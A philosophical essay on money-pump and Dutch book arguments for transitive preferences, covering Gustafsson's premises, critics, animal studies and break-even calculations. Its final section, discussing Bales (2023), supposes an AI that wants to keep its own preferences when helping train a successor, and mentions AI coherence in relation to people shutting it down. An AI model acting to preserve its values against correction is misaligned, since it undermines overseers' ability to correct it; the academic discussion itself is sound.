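On the *diagnostic* reading, the loss is only a symptom. The philosopher David Lewis took this view of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money however things turn out. He remarks that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that we can refuse to do business with any we see coming (quoted in Levy 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*). But he thinks someone who would accept such bets has two contradictory opinions about what the same transaction is worth, which is irrational whether or not it is risky.

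1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) compares accepting the bets to pushing a button that destroys a dollar in your wallet. Someone willing to push it would be making a mistake even if they never came across one.

The evidence from experiments, shops and markets is relevant only to the prudential reading. The diagnostic reading depends on its premises.

### Gustafsson's premises

Gustafsson defends a detailed version of the diagnostic argument. Applied to the recruit, it goes roughly like this:

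1. The recruit could face the Upfront Money Pump, in which the dean first asks for $20 to let him keep A.
2. If he chose by backward induction, he would pay the $20.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
4. If there is any possible situation in which certain preferences force a person to break a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

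The recruit's preferences are therefore irrational even if he retires without ever meeting a corrupt dean.

The third premise applies only if the recruit knows the whole series of offers in advance and could keep A for free by refusing them all. It doesn't specify how large the payment must be. Gustafsson thinks a tiny payment is enough, because the exploitation signals irrationality regardless of the size of the loss. He also says he isn't assuming that money pumps are likely or trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects.

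Gustafsson's argument depends on the payment being both required by backward induction and irrational. If the recruit refuses to pay, he goes against his preference for A minus $20 over the B he expects to end up with. If he pays, he breaks the third premise. Someone with orderly preferences would never face this conflict.

One could reply that the recruit can't keep A for free, because he expects to accept a later offer. If a colleague were going to make the later choices for him and swap A for B, we would think it sensible to pay $20 to prevent that. But the recruit makes those choices himself, and Gustafsson again blames the recruit's own preferences for the loss.

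The philosopher Brian Hedden has compared cases like this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does what is best for them whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither player is irrational, so perhaps none of the recruit's successive selves is either. Gustafsson objects that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, whereas the recruit's selves all have the same preferences and know what the earlier ones did, so we would expect them to coordinate. They don't, because sharing a cyclic ranking isn't enough for them to agree on a plan. That supports Gustafsson if we already think a ranking ought to make agreement possible, but a defender of cyclic preferences may reject that assumption.

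### Why should an unlikely situation matter?

The fourth premise makes rarity irrelevant. Gustafsson defends it by saying there is no rational luck, so whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in. A second recruit might have exactly the same preferences as the first but be at a university where the contracts are fixed and nobody takes bribes. The two recruits are in the same state of mind, so if it makes the first irrational, it seems unfair to excuse the second because his dean doesn't take bribes.

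The obvious objection is that many sensible habits would fail in some possible situation. A doctor might use a rule of thumb that works for every patient she will ever see but would harm someone with a disease that nobody has. We wouldn't call her a bad doctor for using it. Why judge the second recruit more harshly if his preferences serve him well in every choice he actually faces?

Unlike the recruit, the doctor can drop her rule when she notices that a patient is unusual, because she also has the aim of curing people. Gustafsson's argument is about preferences that already take account of everything the recruit cares about, so the recruit has no further aim that would give him a reason to drop them. If he would change his ranking on seeing the dean's list of offers, the ranking was only a rule of thumb. Gustafsson would count this as support for his argument, as he would the revised preferences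 of someone who keeps to a plan.

A more serious difficulty is that the ban on luck only requires us to judge both recruits alike. We could decide that the first is irrational because he pays, and conclude that the second is too. Or we could decide that the second is rational because his reasons for each comparison are understandable, and conclude that the first is too. In that case, paying the dean is an unlucky result of reasonable preferences, and the third premise has an exception. The choice depends on which judgement we are more confident about. Gustafsson's judgement seems stronger to me when I think about the $20 than when I think about the three contracts.

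Rabinowicz questions the link between exploitation and irrationality by comparing cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, roughly the principle that people should trust the opinions they expect to have later. Suppose a man thinks at noon that he has a 50% chance of winning a darts match that night, but knows that after a few drinks he will put his chances at 90%. At noon he would accept 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if he wins, and in the evening he would buy it back for 90 cents. A bookie can therefore take 40 cents from him whether he wins or loses, although he is right at noon not to trust his evening opinion.

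Gustafsson could say that this loss still comes from a fault, the man's drunken overconfidence. The example shows that we can't tell where the fault is just from a guaranteed loss. But the recruit is sober throughout and never changes his mind, so if his loss comes from a fault at all, his preferences are the obvious place to look.

### Could someone punish any preference?

If one possible situation is enough to show that a preference is irrational, the fourth premise might seem to imply that every preference is irrational. Suppose a billionaire who reads minds charges a $20 fine to anyone who prefers tea to coffee. Preferring tea would then cost money, but nobody would conclude that tea drinkers are irrational.

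The premise doesn't imply that they are, because it is about preferences that force someone to break a requirement of rationality, and the tea drinker breaks none. He just has less money. If the billionaire offers to cancel the fine for $10 and the tea drinker accepts, he still hasn't paid for something he could have kept for free, because refusing would have cost him $20. The recruit, by contrast, could have kept both his contract and his money by refusing three offers.

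The billionaire might instead give tea drinkers a drug that makes them throw their money away. They would then behave irrationally because of the drug, not because of their preferences. So the fourth premise has to mean that a person breaks the requirement by following the preferences in question, as the recruit does when he pays.

Only the diagnostic reading allows this distinction. Someone who objects to cyclic preferences because of what they cost has to treat a $20 fine and a $20 payment to the dean as equally bad.

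### An endless series of offers

A premise about every possible situation must also hold in very strange ones. Suppose a recruit has perfectly orderly preferences, and the dean offers him $1, then another $1, and so on without end. The recruit can stop at any time and keep what he has received, but if he accepts every offer, he must give it all back and pay $20. At each point, taking another dollar looks better than stopping. If he therefore accepts every offer, he ends up paying for what he could have kept for free, which seems to show that preferring more money to less is irrational.

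Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction. Suppose rationality required the recruit to accept every offer. At the first offer, he would then expect to accept the rest and lose $20. He would do better to refuse, so rationality can't require him to accept every offer. Gustafsson adds a cautious rule to show that rationality doesn't even permit him to accept them all. The rule forbids choosing an option if a rational person could go on from it to a result worse than any they could rationally reach from the alternative.

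The recruit can therefore avoid being exploited, but wherever he stops, he could have had another dollar. Gustafsson concedes that passing up that dollar can't count as irrational, or his argument would prove too much. He objects only to paying an exploiter for something one could have kept by walking away, not to every choice that leaves someone with less than they could have had.

This makes the third premise narrower than it first appears. Someone who stops at $5 when he could have had $6 is a dollar worse off than he needed to be, just like someone who pays the dean a dollar for nothing. Gustafsson thinks giving an exploiter a free profit is a separate worry. Many people would probably agree, but if the loss is only a symptom, it isn't obvious why it matters who gets the dollar.

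### What is the loss a symptom of?

Philosophers who study belief have looked for the underlying fault that exposes a person to a guaranteed loss. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. She would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls the price divided by the amount at stake, here 0.6, a betting quotient.) The two bets cost her $1.20 and are certain to return $1.

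She would never pay $1.20 for a dollar. But the two bets together always pay a dollar, so she values the same thing at $1 under one description and $1.20 under another. Brian Skyrms, Brad Armendt and David Christensen have defended versions of the view that the bookie only illustrates roughly this kind of fault. The woman has the fault even if she hates gambling and has never met a bookie. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) presents Armendt's version as a way to avoid many of the well-known objections to the betting argument.

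They developed this view for beliefs, but we can apply it to the recruit. He approves of swapping A for C, C for B, and B for A minus $20. Together these swaps amount to trading A for A minus $20, a trade he rejects. He therefore seems to judge the same change differently depending on whether it comes in three steps or one.

In both cases, though, the fault appears only if we assume that separate judgements should add up. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, a blog post, points out that someone who cares about the net result of all her bets may have no reason to accept each of them. For preferences, we would have to assume that a series of improvements is itself an improvement. That assumption is very close to transitivity, and the self-torturer, who likes every step but hates the result, would deny it. The dramatization shows clearly what is strange about the recruit's preferences, but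 it probably won't persuade anyone who doubts that preferences must be transitive.

The view is disputed even for beliefs. Maher, in *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments*, argues that Christensen and others fail to separate the betting argument from the aim of avoiding a loss. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a logical test by which a person is incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. On this test, the betting arguments for the rules of probability work, but the one for Reflection fails. That fits the case of the man with the darts match, who can face a certain loss without being incoherent at noon.

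According to *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), Christensen also argued that degrees of belief are connected to much more than betting. Someone confident that their partner loves them may bet on it, but will also feel joy and make plans. A willingness to make bad bets is therefore only one sign among several of what a person believes. This complication matters less for preferences, which are more closely tied to choices. If the recruit's choices go wrong, it is harder to say that his preferences played no part.

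### All three contracts on the desk

If the loss is only a symptom, perhaps the argument doesn't need it. Gustafsson (2013) argued that instead of making a series of offers, the dean can put all three contracts on the desk and tell the recruit to pick one. Whichever one the recruit picks, he likes another better, and Gustafsson considered it irrational to choose an option when a preferred one is available.

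This argument is *synchronic*, meaning that everything happens at one time, so looking ahead and sticking to a plan can't help the recruit. The argument also doesn't depend on how many exploiters there are. It returns to Davidson and colleagues' main objection to Mr. S.'s preferences.

However, the rule that one should never pick an option when a preferred one is available assumes that some option will always be left to pick. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational will want a different rule. Gustafsson describes one in his later book, which excludes an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. This rule allows A, because C beats A but doesn't beat B, which A beats. It allows B and C for the same reason. It excludes A minus $20, because A beats that option and also beats B, the only contract that option beats. If this rule is acceptable, the recruit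 can rationally pick any of the three contracts from the desk.

Levy attacks the argument at another point. Gustafsson assumes that the recruit's preferences between pairs of contracts also apply when he can see all three. Levy illustrates the gap with John Broome's example of a man called Maurice, who prefers

- visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps
- staying at home to visiting Rome
- mountaineering to staying at home.

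Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering. If he can also visit Rome, he may happily go there, which will seem cultured and not cowardly.

We could say that Maurice doesn't have cyclic preferences, because staying at home when the only alternative is Rome and staying at home as a coward are different options for him. He prefers staying at home to Rome when Rome is the only alternative, Rome to the Alps, and the Alps to staying at home as a coward. Levy accepts that this may be right about Maurice. But there has to be some limit on splitting options, just as Gustafsson needs a limit on which differences in history count. So in some cases the person must be required to treat the two versions of an option as equivalent.

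He then argues that even those people can make a satisfactory choice. Suppose the recruit really has cyclic preferences and no excuse like Maurice's. He prefers C when he sees only A and C, but he may not prefer C to A when B is also on the desk, and he might then be quite content with A. Some of the Warwick students may have done something similar, since their rankings of three gambles didn't always fit their choices between pairs.

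Levy concludes that the synchronic argument, like the original, describes a problem that arises only rarely and that people can avoid while keeping their cyclic preferences. Rarity does little to weaken the argument if one possible case is enough, as Gustafsson thinks. Avoidability is a more serious objection, because it suggests that a person could have cyclic preferences between pairs and never be forced into a choice they regret.

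But Levy's recruit is a little hard to understand. He has to treat C as the same option whether the alternative is A or B, because the alternative isn't a good reason to value C differently. It is strange, then, that the presence of both alternatives should be a good reason. He is also still exposed to the Upfront Money Pump if he considers only the two outcomes that each choice effectively decides between. To avoid it, he would have to treat all three contracts as available throughout, even after turning one down.

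Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, agrees with Gustafsson that losing money isn't what makes cyclic choices irrational, but rejects the synchronic argument for another reason. If preferences are revealed by choices, then whichever contract the recruit picks is the one he most prefers. A single choice can't reveal a cycle, so cycles require choices at different times. That conclusion depends on this theory of preference. If preferences are dispositions that last for a while, as Davidson and colleagues suggested, the recruit can already have cyclic preferences when he chooses among all three contracts in the dean's office.

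### Being safe from pumps without a consistent ranking

The diagnostic reading treats being open to exploitation as evidence of a fault. But someone who can't be money-pumped may still have disorderly preferences. In *On Money Pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and prove that behaviour can meet this definition while satisfying none of the standard assumptions about consistency.

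Like the recruit whose policy is to keep A, a person can be invulnerable just by never trading. Cubitt and Sugden therefore add a requirement of *maximal opportunism*, which is meant to exclude people who stay safe by ignoring good opportunities. Behaviour can meet both requirements and still satisfy none of the usual assumptions.

Cubitt and Sugden need two further conditions to get those assumptions back. Together with maximal opportunism, these conditions imply that a person's choices fit a single ranking and obey the sure-thing principle, which roughly says that a choice between two gambles shouldn't depend on the outcomes they share. Someone who wants to derive a consistent ranking this way must therefore defend the extra conditions too, because people's dislike of being exploited isn't enough to derive it.

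The result doesn't refute Gustafsson, because he assumes that a rational person, besides wanting to avoid losses, chooses by backward induction and considers only the options still open. People who avoid losses by taking account of offers they have already refused violate the last of these assumptions, and his argument against them is the same as his argument against resolute choice. If that argument fails, cyclic preferences don't force anyone to pay the dean, so the fourth premise doesn't apply, however common corrupt deans are.

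## When is it worth the effort to remove a cycle?

Finding a cycle in one's preferences takes time, and removing it means giving up a preference one may have good reason to hold. Most people would probably lose more by doing this than they will ever lose to money pumps, but it can be worthwhile for someone who trades all day.

### The price of coherence

Checking a person's preferences among 20 jobs for cycles takes about 48 minutes of their time, because they have to compare 190 pairs at 15 seconds each. A computer can then check the answers in an instant. If the person strictly prefers one job in every pair, it only needs to check the 1,140 groups of three, because every longer cycle contains three jobs that form a cycle themselves. For example, if the person prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, they must also prefer either C to A, which makes A, B and C a cycle, or A to C, which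 makes A, C and D a cycle.

Mistakes make the answers hard to use. Someone with a perfect ranking who gets 10% of the choices wrong will still produce about 100 false cycles. Answering every question twice takes over an hour and a half, and about eight false cycles still appear both times.

Reversing a preference to break a real loop can also create new loops, because the same pair of jobs belongs to 17 other groups of three. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* points out that full consistency can require people to solve NP-hard problems. Finding the smallest number of reversals that would remove every loop is one such problem.

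As a shortcut, a person can write down a ranking and follow it from then on. Inserting 20 jobs into a list one at a time takes fewer than 70 comparisons. But if their preferences contain cycles, the final ranking depends on the order in which they insert the jobs, and they won't know which preferences they have given up.

The dean's recruit could easily lose more by giving up a preference than by risking the pump. Suppose he would pay up to $100 to have contract A instead of B, and he breaks his cycle by deciding that B is better. If an honest dean later offers him just those two contracts, he will take B, which is $100 worse by his present preferences. His expected loss from the pump was 6 cents when one dean in a thousand was corrupt. So if the chance of such an honest offer is more than 6 in 10,000, he can expect to lose more by removing the cycle than by keeping it.

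This calculation uses the preferences that are in dispute. Gustafsson would presumably not count giving up an irrational preference as a loss. The recruit also loses nothing if he discovers that he preferred A only because he had misread the contract. He does lose something if, after looking carefully, he still thinks the higher rank is worth more than the extra $500.

### A break-even calculation

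Removing a cycle pays if

*n* × *L* > *k*/*T* + *r*

where *n* is the number of pumps someone can expect to meet in a year, *L* is what each takes before they stop, *k* is the cost of checking and repair, *T* is the number of years before they need to check again, and *r* is the yearly cost of acting against the preference they gave up. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Shopper | Securities trader | Automated trading program |
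|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps per year | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Loss before stopping | $20 | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| **Exposure per year** | **$0.02** | **$2,000** | **$36,000** |
| Checking and repair | $40 every four years | $1,000 every year | $10,000 every six months |
| Preference given up, per year | $2 | $500 | $1,000 |
| **Cost per year** | **$12** | **$1,500** | **$21,000** |

The shopper should leave the cycle alone, because money pumps would have to be 600 times as common for removing it to be worth the effort. On these figures, the trader should remove his cycle. But if he would notice the pump after losing $10,000, his exposure falls to $1,000 a year and removing the cycle is no longer worth the effort.

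The program loses so much because it trades fast. At 50 cents a round and 20 rounds a second, it loses $36,000 in the hour before anyone checks it. Its owner could remove the cycle for $21,000 a year, or add a line of code that stops all trading after a loss of $1,000. With that limit, the exposure drops to $1,000 a year, and removing the cycle costs far more than it saves. Like the recruit's policies for dealing with the dean, a cap on losses can prevent much of the harm that coherent preferences would prevent, with less effort.

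The calculation leaves out losses that happen without an exploiter. Someone like the self-torturer is certain to face the series of offers, and the loss is enormous, so an hour spent looking for the cycle would be worth it.

### Can cyclic choices pay?

The only reason given so far for keeping a cycle is that removing it takes too much effort. Some economists and biologists have asked whether a cycle could also be beneficial.

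In a preliminary draft, *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences*, Turocy (2005) starts from the idea that an animal with inconsistent choices would rarely be exploited in nature, because chance events are unlikely to occur in the right order. If cycles also helped the animal get something it couldn't get otherwise, evolution might favour them.

In Turocy's model, an agent repeatedly gets a random pair of goods and consumes one of the two. It wants to consume the goods in certain proportions over the long run. If there are three goods and every pair is equally likely, an agent that always picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 consumes each good a third of the time. No single ranking achieves this, because the agent would never consume the good at the bottom. But an agent can get the same result by tossing a coin before each choice and following the ranking 1, 2, 3 on heads and 3, 2, 1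 on tails. Turocy proves that an agent can always mix rankings to reach any proportions it could reach with the help of cyclic choices.

He concludes that cycles may do harm and have no benefit, at least in this setting. But the proof assumes that randomising takes no effort, and an animal with a fixed cyclic rule doesn't need to randomise. The model also leaves out hunger and danger, because earlier choices don't affect what the agent wants or will be offered next.

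Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, reach a different answer by taking the future into account. They show that the strategy that maximises an animal's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing, can produce intransitive choices, because an option the animal doesn't choose today can still matter as insurance against a run of bad luck. As Veit (2024) describes the model in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, an animal trying to survive the winter chooses between feeding places that differ in predation risk and the chance of finding food. Its choices are intransitive when its energy reserves are moderate.

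A much smaller example, with invented figures, shows how this can happen. A bird has two days of winter left and can survive one day without food but not two. There are three places where it might feed:

| Place | Chance that a predator kills it that day | Chance that it finds food if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 80% |

Only two of the places are open, the same two on both days, and the bird must visit one each day. If it finds food on the first day, it can go to the safer place on the second. If it doesn't, it must find food on the second day, so it goes wherever it is most likely to both escape predators and eat. That chance is 56% (0.7 × 0.8) at C, 37.5% at B and 20% at A.

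If A and B are open and the bird starts at A, it finds food 20% of the time and then spends a safe second day there. The other 80% of the time it has to try B. Its chance of surviving is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375, or 50%. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Places open | Chance of surviving both days | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50.0% starting at A, 51.6% starting at B | B |
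| B and C | 49.1% starting at B, 49.8% starting at C | C |
| A and C | 64.8% starting at A, 63.8% starting at C | A |

So the bird picks B over A, C over B, and A over C, with the same reserves each time. It can risk a hungry first day at A if it can fall back on C, but not if it can fall back only on B.

The bird only wants to survive, and it always takes the higher of two percentages. All six percentages fit into a single ranking, even though the choices look like a strict cycle. Starting at A with C available tomorrow is a better prospect than starting at A with B available tomorrow. An exploiter couldn't pump a bird that understood this, because the bird might pay to have C available instead of B alongside A, but it would never pay to change back.

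Veit uses the model to answer the money-pump argument. He says we should judge a whole strategy, not each choice in isolation. For example, Bob takes a steak on his first visit to a buffet, a salad on his second and peaches on his third. This reply defends Bob and the bird, whose strategies serve them well, but it doesn't help the recruit, because paying $60 to end up with the contract he started with is a bad strategy overall.

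Bob's circumstances have changed by the time he takes the salad, because he has already eaten a steak. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that experimenters can easily mistake such changes for irrationality in animals. People can read a description of their options, but animals have to learn about theirs by trying them, which may leave the animals hungrier or better fed.

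The researchers tested this on starlings, using a different kind of inconsistency. The birds chose between a larger amount of food and a shorter wait, after training that also included one of two inferior options. Their choices seemed to depend on which inferior option they had trained with, although with only six birds this could have been chance (p = 0.06). A second group of six got extra food so that both kinds of training left them equally well fed, and they showed no sign of the effect. Groups this small could have missed a weak effect, but in a separate test without inferior options, the amount the birds had eaten did change their choices.

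According to the University of Bristol's press release *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a later model by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston produces intransitive choices even when the individual's state, including its hunger, doesn't change. The model assumes that some foods take longer to eat than others and that what is available now indicates what will be available soon. A bird might eat a small seed before a large one because the large one will probably still be there afterwards. It is then choosing between "small, probably followed by large" and "large, with the small one perhaps gone". The economist Herbert Gintis comments in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that such choices only seem to violate transitivity, because there are really more than three options. This seems right, and it applies equally to the bird in winter.

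Other animals may have something closer to a real cycle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, preferred one smell to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. The researchers traced this to the way the smells interact in single sensory neurons, and ruled out Condorcet's paradox among worms with different rankings as the cause. The cycle doesn't seem to benefit the worms. We also don't know how often they meet such a combination of smells in the soil, because the researchers had to search for doses that made the cycle reliable, much as Butler and Pogrebna designed their gambles.

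*Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey that made cyclic choices between foods when it was full. A full monkey probably cares little which food it gets, so it loses little by choosing inconsistently. By contrast, *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* reports consistent choices between mates, where a bad choice could leave a fly with fewer offspring.

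The best reason to keep a true cycle is that it may come from a quick rule of thumb that usually works well. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that evolution favours rules that perform well overall, and that bad decisions can be a side effect. The recruit's rule for comparing contracts, for example, is quick and usually gives a sensible answer, although it also gives him a strict cycle. If the rule saves him an hour of deliberation for each job offer, it is worth far more to him than the 6 cents of exposure. It becomes a problem if he uses it somewhere new, where someone can choose which offers he sees.

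### Waiting until someone tries to exploit it

A person could keep such a rule for everyday use and repair the cycle only when there is a real threat of exploitation. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* takes roughly this position, and compares worrying about every possible pump to never going outside because somebody might attack you. Waiting also makes the repair smaller. If a dean has only three contracts to offer, the recruit needs to compare three pairs rather than 190.

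A person with cyclic preferences may notice a money pump too late to avoid losing money. Lichtenstein's student needed two trades to see the problem, and a program can lose thousands of dollars before its owner notices. In the Upfront Money Pump, the recruit loses his $20 at the first offer, so he has no earlier losses to warn him.

Whether to wait before removing a cycle depends on the size of the first loss. If the trader in the table removes his cycle now, he pays $1,500 for the year. If he waits until he meets a pump, he has a 10% chance of paying the $1,500 plus whatever he loses before he notices the pump. Waiting is cheaper on average only if that loss is less than $13,500. The shopper, with a 0.1% chance of losing $20, can safely wait.

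It would be better for people with cyclic preferences to watch for situations where they could be exploited than to watch for losses. Before a negotiation where the same goods may change hands several times, or where the other side knows their preferences and controls the order of the offers, it makes sense to rank the few options involved and stick to that ranking. This takes a few minutes and doesn't change their other preferences. It fails when they don't recognise the situation, and an exploiter would presumably try to keep them from recognising it.

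### Would a capable AI remove its cycles?

Whether coherence is worth the effort matters in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some writers argue that highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. Maximising expected utility means giving each possible outcome a value, weighting each value by the probability the system assigns to that outcome, and taking the action with the highest total. These writers reason that any other way of choosing leaves a system open to money pumps, and that capable systems will avoid being pumped.

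Bales (2023) rejects this inference in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. Maximising expected utility follows from four rules: transitivity, being able to compare any two options, and two rules about gambles. One of the rules about gambles is *continuity*, which means roughly that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a chance of A if the risk of getting C instead is small enough. Nobody has found a money pump against people who break this rule. At most, they will pay a penny to avoid a chance of C, however tiny, but they do get a lower risk of C in return.

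The second claim Bales challenges is that capable systems will avoid being pumped. The argument for it is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, less competent systems will drop out of use, and AI will help improve later systems. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should remove exploitable preferences.

Bales agrees that there is pressure to remove cycles but doubts that it will remove every one. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce Condorcet cycles. Presumably these cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. The comparison is suggestive at best, because each director may have a ranking without cycles and would probably object if the board paid twice for the same thing, while a single agent with a cycle has no colleague to object.

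His argument that removing cycles may not be worth the effort is stronger. Exploiting an AI system would take the same knowledge and goods as exploiting a person, and even a perfectly coherent system would remain open to fraud, threats and traders who know more than it does. The effort could instead go into teaching the system to understand the stock market, which might protect its money better. Full coherence also takes a lot of computation, although a system could approximate it with less.

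An AI with cyclic preferences might also want to keep them. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is helping to train its successor. A coherent successor must lack one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it may spend resources to get A instead of C, which the first AI considers a worse outcome. (Bales notes that this assumes the first AI cares what happens regardless of which system brings it about.) As with the recruit, any way of removing the cycle gives something up by the standards of whoever has it.

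Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He doesn't quantify either, which would be hard to do for a technology that doesn't exist yet. He accepts the weaker claim that exploitation will push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, mostly in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

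Even if the stronger claim were true, we could predict little from it about what an AI will do. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We can still describe it as maximising expected utility if we say it values "an apple at time 3" more than "a carrot at time 3". To predict what it will do, we would need to know something about its goals.

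People discussing the same inference online have asked who would money-pump a superintelligence. Traders in financial markets might exploit some of its inconsistencies, but an AI could learn to be consistent about shares without becoming consistent about everything else. One reply is that we only need to predict that an AI will be coherent enough in practice that people can't count on its inconsistencies to help them shut it down, not that it will be perfectly coherent.

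The case for strong pressure to remove cycles is better for agents that trade a great deal, because losses grow with the number of trades while the effort of removing a cycle stays about the same. Say one trade in a million starts a pump that takes $5. A person who makes 500 trades a year loses a quarter of a cent. An AI system whose copies make 20 million trades a day loses $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, and its developer can fix all the copies at once. The copies also share their preferences, so an exploiter who finds a cycle in one can use it against the rest. Exploiters usually have trouble finding out what their victims prefer, but Bales himself mentions that an adversary might get hold of an AI's source code, which would solve that problem.

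But a developer who sees a system losing $100 a day can fix the particular preferences responsible or limit how much the system can lose. Heavy trading therefore gives a developer good reason to remove cycles from an AI's preferences over the goods it trades, but much less reason to remove cycles among outcomes that nobody can buy or sell.
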